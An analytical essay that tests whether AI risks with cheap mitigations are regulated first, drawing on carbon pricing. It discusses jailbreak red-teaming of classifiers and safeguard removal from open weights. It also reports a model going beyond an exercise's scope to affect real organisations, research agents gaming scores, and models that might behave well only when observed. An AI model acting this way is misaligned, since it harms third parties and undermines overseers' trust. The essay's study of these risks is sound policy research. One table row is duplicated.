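# Sorting AI Risks by the Cost of Mitigating Them to Predict Which Will Be Regulated

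## The climate pattern and the prediction it suggests for AI

Governments regulate some dangers closely and leave others almost alone. This may be because lawmakers find it easier to pass a rule when the people who must obey it can comply cheaply. Climate policy is the usual example. Several rich jurisdictions charge power stations heavily for their emissions but go much easier on cement works and steel mills, which, unlike power stations, have no cheap clean alternative. Some risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also cost far more to reduce than others. If the climate pattern carried over, lawmakers would act early on the AI risks that have a cheap remedy and neglect the rest. The rules in force or under debate by December 2026 allow a first test of this prediction.

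### Hard-to-abate sectors

Analysts call a sector "hard-to-abate" when it has no cheap, widely available alternative to the processes that emit its greenhouse gases. *What are "hard-to-abate" emissions*, an explainer from the climate organisation Project Drawdown, lists aviation, shipping, trucking and heavy industry (makers of materials such as cement, steel and chemicals). Together they directly emit about a fifth of the world's greenhouse gases. Some of these emissions are not especially hard to cut, since factories can save energy or electrify some steps. The rest are harder because some come from the chemistry of the process rather than from fuel, and others come from furnaces that need more than 1,000°C. Aircraft and container ships need fuels that are more energy-dense than any battery now on sale. The equipment is also expensive and lasts a long time, so owners replace it slowly.

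Power generation and cement show the contrast. Electricity from a wind farm is the same product as electricity from a coal plant, so a power company can change how it generates electricity without changing what it sells. A cement kiln running entirely on clean energy would still release carbon dioxide (CO₂), because heating the raw material drives off the carbon it contains. To avoid those emissions, producers would have to change the material or the process.

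Suppose a government orders both industries to cut emissions sharply. The power company can build a different kind of plant, its customers keep their lights on, and the firms that sell wind turbines and solar panels have a reason to lobby for the order. The cement company can make less cement, buy equipment that few plants have tried, or pay to keep emitting. Builders face higher prices, and no large industry has a finished alternative to sell and therefore a reason to lobby for the order. Cheap substitutes might therefore make restrictions politically possible, an idea that scholars of policy sequencing have worked out in more detail. So far this is only an argument, and the record supports it less well than one might expect.

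### Coverage, and what firms actually pay

Carbon pricing is the easiest record to examine. A carbon price charges emitters for each tonne of CO₂, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Some governments levy it as a tax. Others run an emissions trading system, in which the state issues permits that firms can buy and sell, and each firm must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. The World Bank tracks the share of global emissions these schemes cover, and *World Bank: Carbon pricing schemes cover 28% of global emissions* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) gives the breakdown by sector from the bank's 2025 report.

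| Sector | Share of global emissions under a carbon price, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Power | 51% |
| Industry | 43% |
| Mining | 15% |
| Buildings | 13% |
| Transport | 12% |
| Aviation | 10% |
| Waste | 2% |
| Agriculture | 0% |

The overall share has changed little since then. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) puts it at just over 29%, under 87 policies with an average price of nearly $21 a tonne.

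Power at the top of the table and farming at the bottom seem to fit the pattern, but the sectors in between do not. Industry, which includes the classic hard-to-abate processes, is only eight points below power. Buildings and transport are far lower, even though householders can buy heat pumps and drivers can buy electric cars.

Much of industry's coverage is recent, and much of it is Chinese. In 2025 China extended its national trading system from power stations to cement, steel and aluminium. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025), follows 79 countries, and the OECD estimates that this one change could lift the share of industry's energy-related CO₂ under trading systems from 15% to 37%. But coverage says little about cost, because governments often give permits away. The name for this is free allocation. A formula in Global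 Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), a report from a joint Harvard and MIT programme, separates the parts:

effective carbon cost = headline price × coverage × (1 − relief share)

The headline price is the market price of a permit or the rate of the tax. Coverage is the fraction of an industry's emissions that the scheme includes. The relief share is the fraction of the bill that free permits cancel. For example, a Chinese steel plant that emits a million tonnes a year receives at least 970,000 free permits under the 2025 rules, so it has to buy at most 30,000. At China's headline price of $8.67, those permits cost the plant at most 26 cents per tonne emitted. The project's estimate for Chinese steel as a whole is six cents. The project's estimates for 2025 include the following, in dollars per tonne.

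| Jurisdiction | Headline price | Power | Steel | Cement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 82.97 | 82.97 | 36.56 | 12.76 |
| United Kingdom | 62.36 | 86.01 | 11.85 | 13.26 |
| New Zealand | 32.00 | 32.00 | 3.72 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 67.95 | 8.58 | 8.03 | 1.56 |
| China | 8.67 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Chile | 5.00 | 4.59 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

(British power stations pay more than the headline price because the United Kingdom adds a separate charge.)

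The pattern is clear in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, where power companies pay the full carbon price or more and cement makers pay a fraction of it or nothing. It is weaker elsewhere. Canada and China also charge power stations less than the full price, and Chile charges everyone about the same. The OECD found that power companies in trading systems worldwide received 91% of their permits free in 2023, compared with 87% for industry. This is mostly because of China, which accounts for nearly half of the power sector's emissions in the 79 countries and at the time gave away every permit in its national system. In the EU system, power companies received 2.3% of their permits free and industry received 77.7%.

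The European figures need qualifying because the free permits lawmakers gave heavy industry reduce its costs more than its incentive to cut emissions. A cement maker can sell its spare permits, so it still earns the market price for each tonne it avoids emitting. The OECD estimates that European industry in 2023 faced an average charge of about €65 on an additional tonne of emissions, but about €22 across all tonnes.

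The other, more important caution here is that governments justify free permits mainly by foreign competition, fearing that production will move to countries without a carbon price. Steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser are both exposed to trade and hard to clean up, while electricity is rarely traded over long distances. The gap between power and cement might reflect the cost of cutting emissions, the threat of imports, or both, and these figures cannot separate the two.

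Recent European politics suggests that leniency towards heavy industry is hard to end. Existing law would phase out free permits by 2034 for industries that the EU protects with a levy on the carbon in imported goods. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). In return, companies would have to invest at least the value of their free permits, but they would receive 80% of the permits once their plan is approved, and only the last 20% would depend on verified results, according to Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026). Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that a compromise text leaked in November contained concessions on free permits that environmental groups opposed.

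Governments are also moving to regulate some hard-to-abate sectors. The same Commission proposal would extend the carbon price to more international flights, and aviation is as hard to abate as any sector on the list. In 2026, India launched a trading scheme that Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* (2026) describes as aimed at hard-to-abate sectors. The scheme limits emissions per unit of output for about 490 industrial entities, though iron and steel have no targets yet. Denmark plans to tax farm emissions from 2030.

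Buildings and road transport are the remaining exceptions to the pattern, with low coverage although substitutes exist. Road transport is an exception mostly because governments already tax fuel. When the OECD counts fuel duties as an implicit carbon price, only 6% of road emissions are unpriced, and the average duty, where one applies, is €97 per tonne of CO₂, well above most carbon prices. Governments have long used these duties to raise revenue, so they are weak evidence about climate policy in either direction. Fuel duties don't explain the low coverage of buildings. Even with the duties included, more than half of building emissions carry no price, and governments often grant households reduced rates or exemptions on heating gas. Governments seem reluctant to impose costs that voters can see, even where substitutes exist. Canada stopped applying its federal fuel charge in April 2025,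 and Ireland delayed a scheduled rise in its carbon tax when fuel prices climbed.

The climate record supports a narrower claim than the popular one. The availability of cheap substitutes does not reliably predict which sectors a rule covers, but in some rich jurisdictions it correlates with how much the rule costs the firms it covers. Anyone applying the comparison to AI has to record coverage and stringency separately, because a law can apply to every company in an industry and require almost nothing of them.

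### The prediction for AI

In this prediction, mitigation cost is the money, delay or lost usefulness required to reduce a given risk by a stated amount, including costs to users and society. Specifying the amount prevents a measure that achieves nothing from counting as a low-cost mitigation. A mitigation is mature if it is already in routine use, someone has measured its effect, and a regulator can check it.

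The cost prediction then has two halves:

- **The cheap half:** risks with cheap mitigations get regulated.
- **The costly half:** risks without them are neglected.

Either could be true without the other. Lawmakers might seize every cheap remedy and also legislate against dangers that have none.

The closest published argument is *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay by Jacob Steinhardt of the AI evaluation group Transluce. He argues that better measurement and falling costs have repeatedly made regulation possible, with cheap wind and solar power among his examples, and writes that "desired practices can't become standard until they're cheap and replicable". He wants to persuade engineers to build tools that improve measurement and lower costs. He does not sort AI risks by cost or forecast which of them lawmakers will ignore. That sorting, and the test that follows from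 it, are inferences from his argument and the climate record.

Testing the prediction also requires a way to measure how far a government has gone in regulating a risk. A five-step scale of regulation levels is enough for this. The examples for each step come from outside AI to avoid prejudging the AI cases.

| Level | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Farm emissions, which no carbon price covered in 2025 |
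| 1 | Report what you do | The trial phase of the EU's carbon levy on imports, when importers only had to declare emissions |
| 2 | Carry out a named measure | Pasteurise milk before selling it |
| 3 | Meet a required result, or get permission | Fuel-economy standards for American cars |
| 4 | Stop | The United States' ban on leaded petrol in road vehicles |

A risk counts as neglected in a jurisdiction at level 0 or 1, and as regulated at level 2 or above. This cut-off is debatable, because a duty to report can embarrass a company into changing its conduct, and some readers will count that as regulation. The scale also shows what kind of requirement a jurisdiction imposes, but not how demanding it is. China's trading system requires a permit for every tonne a cement works emits, which is formally level 3, but complying costs the works only about a cent a tonne. Each level therefore needs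 a note on what compliance costs.

Crossing cost with regulation gives four boxes, here with a climate example in each, judged by carbon prices alone.

| | Regulated | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap mitigation** | As predicted: European power stations | Against the prediction: gas heating in homes, if heat pumps count as cheap |
| **Costly mitigation** | Against the prediction: Indian heavy industry | As predicted: most farming |

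Cost has to be measured as it stood before the rule, because some laws are technology-forcing. They demand a result that no available technology yet delivers at acceptable cost, and if such a law succeeds, the remedy looks cheap afterwards. Measurement is also harder for AI than for climate, because emissions can be counted in tonnes but there is no such unit for the risk that an AI system deceives people or escapes control. Any placement in the table therefore involves judgement.

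### Why a missing remedy might mean a missing rule

A simple inequality shows how cost could matter and what might outweigh it. Call it the enactment condition. A rule passes when

S × R > W × C

where S is public concern about the risk, R is the amount of risk the rule removes, W is the strength of organised opposition, and C is the cost of the rule. This is an illustration and not an established model. The quantities have no agreed units, and real legislatures have vetoes, deadlines and bargains that it leaves out. Rearranging it is still useful:

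C / R < S / W

The left side is the mitigation cost per unit of risk removed, and the right side is politics. The cost prediction depends on AI risks differing more in mitigation cost than in politics. Someone who thinks public alarm or lobbying decides which rules pass expects the opposite.

Suppose, for illustration, that concern is 3 and opposition is 2, so the right side is 1.5. A labelling rule that costs 1 and removes 1 unit of risk has a ratio of 1, so it passes. When no known technical measure reduces a risk, lawmakers can reduce it only by restricting the activity that produces it, and the cost of the rule is the value of everything people would have gained from that activity. If a restriction removes 10 units of risk and 40 units of value, its ratio is 4, so it fails. With opposition unchanged, concern would have to rise from 3 to above 8 for the restriction to pass.

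A government that wanted no emissions from cement kilns would, with current processes, have to do without most cement, of which the world made about 4 billion tonnes in 2024. The same reasoning makes it plausible that AI risks that are expensive to mitigate are less likely to be regulated. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a regulator who insists on safety is in effect asking companies not to build or sell it, and customers and finance ministries will object as well as the companies.

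The argument has gaps, though. A ban can pass without any technical remedy if the activity is worth little to anyone with influence. Concern can jump after an accident. Lawmakers can also pass a rule that removes very little risk, provided it costs even less, so a country may have a law that barely reduces the risk it addresses. And governments can reduce opposition directly. Europe's free emissions permits can be read this way, since they cut the bills of the firms best able to resist while leaving most of the incentive to cut emissions in place.

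### Four test cases

Four AI risks make a reasonable first test of the prediction. They seem to lie near the two ends of the cost range, where the prediction should be most accurate, so an incorrect result would be more informative than a correct one.

AI systems now produce synthetic text, images, audio and video that people can mistake for the real thing, and fraudsters and propagandists use this content to deceive people. The obvious mitigation is content labelling, which means marking such material either visibly or with a signal that software can read.

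Someone planning an attack can try to anonymously rent computing power, buy access to a capable model, or order synthetic DNA made to their specification. Customer verification means checking who the buyer is before the sale. Banks have done this for decades under the name "know your customer" (KYC).

A **misaligned frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable misaligned system that acts on its own for long periods could do serious damage before anyone noticed. There is no mitigation in routine use that a regulator could check and rely on.

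**Open weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from this, but users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. The only sure way to prevent such misuse is not to publish the weights, which would also deny researchers and companies the benefits.

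As a first guess, labels and identity checks belong in the cheap row, and misalignment and open weights in the costly one. The guess about labels is the least certain of the four, because adding a label costs little but reducing the number of people deceived, which is the goal, may cost more.

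## What it costs to mitigate each AI risk, and how well the mitigations work

Marking a picture as AI-generated or checking a customer's passport appears to cost far less than making a powerful model trustworthy, and the published figures broadly agree. Those figures are much better on cost than on effect. Developers have measured some costs to a fraction of a percent, but almost nobody has measured how many people avoid being deceived because of a label, or how many attacks an identity check stops. Working out a mitigation cost requires figures for both cost and effect, and the figure for effect is often missing.

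Besides the mitigations for the four test cases, this section also covers the filters that companies put on hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and which customers use over the internet. These filters address much the same misuse that people fear from open weights, so comparing the two shows how much the cost and effectiveness of mitigation depend on who runs the model.

### Content labelling

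Developers mark synthetic content in two main ways, and some use both. Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record attached to a file. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and works roughly like this:

1. The image generator writes a short record of which tool made the file and when.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed the content.
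3. It signs the record and the hash with the developer's secret key and adds the result to the file.
4. Software on the viewer's side recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the developer's public certificate. If both match, the record is genuine and nobody has altered the content since.

The record takes very little computing power, since web browsers do similar operations whenever they open a secure page. But it is easily lost because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. Screenshots don't include it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. A missing record also doesn't prove that a picture is AI-generated, because most ordinary photographs never had one. When the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on major platforms in 2025, the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

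A statistical watermark puts the signal into the content itself. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The software then makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but the text ends up with more green tokens than chance would produce. Anyone with the key can count them and compute

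z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The result, z, is how many standard deviations the count lies above chance.

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage would contain 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 has a z of 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 passages. If an editor rewrites the passage until only 112 tokens are green, z falls to 1.7. About one unmarked passage in 22 would score as high, so the mark is useless as evidence. But in a text of 1,200 tokens, the same share of green tokens, 56%, would bring z back to 4.2. Whether a watermark can be detected after editing therefore depends heavily on length. In a follow-up study the same year, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase marked text. At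 a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, they needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, much more than a social media post contains.

Watermarking text costs little more than signing a file. In 2024, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind had tested its SynthID system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated marked and unmarked responses about the same. The watermark is weaker when the model has little choice of words, as in a short factual answer. Watermarks in images and audio spread small changes over many pixels or sound samples, and usually survive compression and light cropping better than metadata does. People who try to remove a watermark of any kind often succeed, and people who want to deceive can also use a tool that doesn't add one.

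Labelling costs developers very little. It costs platforms more, because they have to preserve marks, detect them and show the result to users. Labelling does well on two of the three tests of maturity. It is in routine use, and a regulator can check compliance by generating a few samples and inspecting them. It does badly on the third, measured effect, because the studies above measure whether software can find a mark, not whether labels prevent viewers from being fooled.

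### Customer verification

The most detailed public cost estimate comes from the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American companies that rent out computing power. It mainly targeted foreign hackers, but it also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Under the proposal, a provider would first check whether a customer, or anyone who owns a large share of it, is foreign. For foreign customers, the provider would collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity from documents or other sources before opening the account. It would need a procedure for customers it could not verify, such as refusing or restricting the account, and would keep records for two years after an account closed.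 Each year it would certify to the government that its identification programme was up to date. Foreign companies that resell its services would have to run the same checks. A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by showing that it already had a good programme for deterring abuse.

Commerce estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the identity and filing the record would take an employee 20 minutes on average. It put the total cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed 25 providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, which it reached by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it thought the rule would not affect most of them. That works out to an average of about $11,000 a year per company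 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

The hosting industry considered these numbers far too low. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, compared the Commerce Department's figure of $39 per check with a survey of global banks, which reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. It also objected to the department's assumption that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year. It cited one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The department had allowed about two weeks of a manager's time for this.

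The comparison with banks is the weakest of these objections. The reviews in the survey took between 31 and 210 days, so they were evidently much bigger jobs than confirming who is renting a server. The objection about volume matters more. Even if the department's price of $39 a check is right, checking 1,000 accounts a year costs $39,000 and checking 100,000 costs $3.9 million. The set-up estimate is also a serious objection, though it comes from a single company with a stake in the outcome. Spread over ten years at 7% interest, as the department did for one-off costs, $1 million comes to about $142,000 a year, which is more than the department's highest average for all of a firm's duties combined.

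Identity checks also burden users. The coalition argued that a provider cannot know who is foreign without checking everyone, so Americans would have to hand over their details too. It expected some customers to move to providers abroad, and it worried about people under repressive governments who depend on anonymous services. Commerce did not estimate any of these effects in dollars.

Neither side could show how much abuse the checks would prevent. Commerce acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. The coalition cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, who can use stolen identities, work through hijacked machines or rent from an uncooperative provider overseas.

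That conclusion may not carry over to the AI risk. A hacker can rent a small server for a day under a false name, but a customer training a frontier model needs a very large amount of computing power for weeks, which is harder to hide. A rule confined to such customers would also be much cheaper. Even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.05% to a $10 million computing bill. Someone seeking ordinary access to a capable model is more like the hacker, so the case for identity checks is weaker there.

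Customer verification is only partly mature. Identity checks are routine in banking, many makers of synthetic DNA screen their customers voluntarily, and a regulator can inspect a provider's records and procedures. But nobody has measured the effect of customer verification on the misuse of computing power.

### Safeguards on hosted models

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can check every request and answer with a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that scores each exchange for signs of danger and stops the answer if the score is too high. Anthropic has published the most detailed cost figures, for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

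Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that running a model with the first version of these classifiers, which check inputs and outputs, took 23.7% more computing than running the model alone. The classifiers also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from ordinary users. That would be about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

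A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computing overhead in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built a stronger classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which used about 50% more computing than the old system. They then added a linear probe, a very simple test that screens every exchange using numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computing. The finished system used over 40 times less computing than the stronger classifier on its own. If the old overhead was 23.7%, the new one should be about 1% (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9), though the models changed between versions and this is only a rough calculation. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

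Cunningham and colleagues also measured the safeguards' effectiveness by paying people to try to break them. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions. The table shows how many serious weaknesses they found in each of three successive systems.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts |
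|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version, without probes | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The final system, with probes, did better than all of these. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence, but the company was testing its own product. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though it took them considerable effort.

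Computing is only part of the cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the company's strong biological safeguards among the decisions that had been very costly to it commercially, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The safeguards could be this costly even with a flag rate of 0.05%, because false alarms probably cluster among biologists and chemists. If their work made up 1% of traffic and drew every flag, the classifiers would interrupt 5% of their conversations, and a customer in drug development might well switch to another provider.

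Operating mistakes also affect how well a mitigation works. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had had a gap in coverage for eleven months without the company noticing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. A regulator who had only asked whether classifiers were in place would have missed the gap too.

Still, classifiers on hosted models are probably the most mature of the mitigations here. At least one large developer uses them routinely, their effect is measurable, and an inspector with access to the model could repeat the tests. They work only against dangers that someone can describe in advance, and only while the developer controls the model.

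### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers. Any protection therefore has to be inside the weights and withstand people who can modify them at leisure.

Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models were no worse on unrelated subjects. They were also more than ten times as resistant to being taught the missing knowledge later as models with safeguards added after training.

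If filtering the training data costs 1% of the training budget, it adds $1 million to a $100 million training run. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering suits knowledge found in a recognisable set of documents, and is much less promising for preventing cyberattacks, which mostly require ordinary programming skill. A developer who decides to filter after training has to pay for the whole training run again. Legitimate biologists also lose a useful assistant, and general tests of ability would not reveal that loss.

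Developers can also train a finished model so that its refusals are hard to remove, but the results have been disappointing. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) retested methods whose inventors had reported strong resistance, and found that small changes to the test could make the protection fail. Safeguards for open-weight models must also meet an unusually high standard, because one person who removes the refusals can share the altered copy, and the developer can't fix that copy the way it could fix a hosted model.

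Withholding the weights remains the only sure protection, and it fails if someone steals them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what would-be users lose when weights are withheld. Open weights therefore have a cheap mitigation for one kind of danger and a very expensive one for the rest, with few options in between.

Neither of the cheaper methods is mature. Filtering has a measured effect, but only in fairly small models. A regulator would also need access to the training data to check the filtering.

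### Misalignment

Pricing a mitigation requires knowing how much it reduces the risk. A regulator can ask what it costs to halve the number of successful jailbreaks, because testers can count them before and after. No one can yet put a price on reducing the risk that a frontier model works against its developers, because there is no accepted way to measure that risk and no known method for reducing it to a chosen level. Companies spend money on the problem and sometimes accept delays, but knowing the cost, C, isn't enough to estimate C / R when the risk reduction, R, could be anything from nearly nothing to nearly all of the risk.

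Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The companies gave up development time to do this, but how much risk it removed is unknown.

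This risk has already materialised in testing. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Because the setting was unusual, this figure is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

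A company's own argument that its models are safe enough is about the closest thing to a measurement of the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as ai.rud.is noted. These ratings are honest about the uncertainty, but they are too imprecise for anyone to calculate a cost per unit of risk.

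METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing material that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

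Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto or redact what they wrote, though it removed nothing. If they are right that the models' limited ability is what keeps the risk down, then Anthropic's spending on safeguards does not show what safety would cost, and this protection should shrink as models improve.

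The best evidence on the other side comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could develop some of the mitigations themselves. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour for which tests already exist, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and see the score. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following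 instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test they had not worked on and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, it also carried over to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in the field, covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

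An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs at most $960 per failure, plus the cost of the chips. So the cost can be estimated for a measurable failure in a small model, and it is very low.

A first attempt on a much more capable model also went fairly well. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It used only about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score on the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

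But all of this depends on having a test for the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't target failures that are new, rare or not yet noticed, and that failures which appear only over days of independent work would be much slower and more expensive to study. They did not check whether the gains would last through further heavy training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

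"Misalignment" therefore covers two rather different risks. Known, testable misbehaviour is becoming cheap to reduce. People worry most about a capable model with aims that its developers have not detected, and success in reducing known misbehaviour is weak evidence about that risk. Such success could even be misleading if a model learned to behave well only where someone was likely to look.

### Cheap for the firm, expensive per unit of risk

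A mitigation can cost each company very little and still not be worth the money. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that fraudsters use synthetic voices and videos to deceive a million people a year, and that ten companies make the tools they use. A government is choosing between labels on everything the tools produce and identity checks on everyone who buys access to them.

Labels cost each company $1 million a year. Suppose 40% of deceptions involve these ten companies' tools, 30% of labels are still visible when the content reaches its target, and one target in ten notices a visible label and acts on it. Then labels prevent 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.2% of deceptions. Identity checks cost each company $3 million and stop 15% of the deceptions that involve these tools, or 0.4 × 0.15 = 6% of all deceptions.

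| | Labels | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per company | $1 million | $3 million |
| Cost for all ten companies | $10 million | $30 million |
| Deceptions prevented | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost per deception prevented | $833 | $500 |

Labels cost each company a third as much but cost two-thirds more for each deception prevented. They would cost less on both measures if more than about one target in six heeded them. Studies of watermark detection do not measure that share.

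How cost is measured affects the prediction. A company deciding whether to fight a bill cares mainly about its own costs, but the definition of mitigation cost and the ratio C / R in the enactment condition require the cost per unit of risk removed. If lawmakers favour labels, the reason could be that labels reduce deception cheaply, or merely that they are cheap.

AI risks share no common unit, so the order of the rows below is a judgement. They run roughly from the lowest to the highest cost per unit of risk removed, as the last column shows. Mitigations whose cost per unit is mostly unknown are in the middle, and undetected aims, which have no price, are last.

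| Risk and mitigation | Published cost | Who pays | Effect | Mature? | Cost per unit of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of hosted models: classifiers | Roughly 1% more computing; 0.05% of exchanges flagged | Developers, and scientists whose work triggers false alarms | Strong against known weapons topics | Yes, for those topics | Low |
| Misuse of hosted models: classifiers | Roughly 1% more computing; 0.05% of exchanges flagged | Developers, and scientists whose work triggers false alarms | Strong against known weapons topics | Yes, for those topics | Low |
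| Misalignment, testable failures: retraining | Under $1,000 per failure in small models, plus chips | Developers | Clear reductions on tests | No | Low in small models, unknown at the frontier |
| Anonymous misuse: customer verification | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year across US providers; industry expects more | Providers and their customers | Unmeasured, and disputed | Partly: routine in banking | Unknown, probably lower for very large computing purchases |
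| Synthetic content: metadata and watermarks | Negligible computing | Developers a little, platforms more | Software can often find marks, but editing and re-uploading lose many; effect on deception unmeasured | In use and checkable, effect unproven | Unknown, possibly high |
| Misalignment, testable failures: retraining | Under $1,000 per failure in small models, plus chips | Developers | Clear reductions on tests | No | Low in small models, unknown at the frontier |
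| Misalignment, undetected aims in frontier models | None can be quoted | Developers, and everyone exposed to the risk | No method known to deliver a stated reduction | No | No price |

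## The case that rules follow cheap mitigations

If the cost of mitigation determines which AI rules pass, laws should cover risks that are cheap to reduce before those that aren't. Someone would first find a cheap way to reduce a risk and a way to check that it works. Some companies would adopt it, and lawmakers could then require it of the rest with little opposition.

### Measurement and falling costs

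Jacob Steinhardt argues for something close to the claim that rules follow cheap mitigations in *Building technology to drive AI governance*. He thinks voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the tools to do it well, partly because "we can't regulate what we can't measure" and partly because careful oversight is still expensive. He supports this with examples from climate policy and food safety.

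Oil and gas operations used to leak large amounts of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and outsiders did not know which sites were responsible. Infrared imaging from satellites then let them trace a leak to its operator. According to Steinhardt, operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU has since required imported fossil fuels to meet satellite-verified standards.

American fuel-economy standards depended on the chassis dynamometer. It simulates road resistance while a car runs in a laboratory, so a regulator can repeat a test and get the same result. Once the government published standard ratings, carmakers began to advertise them.

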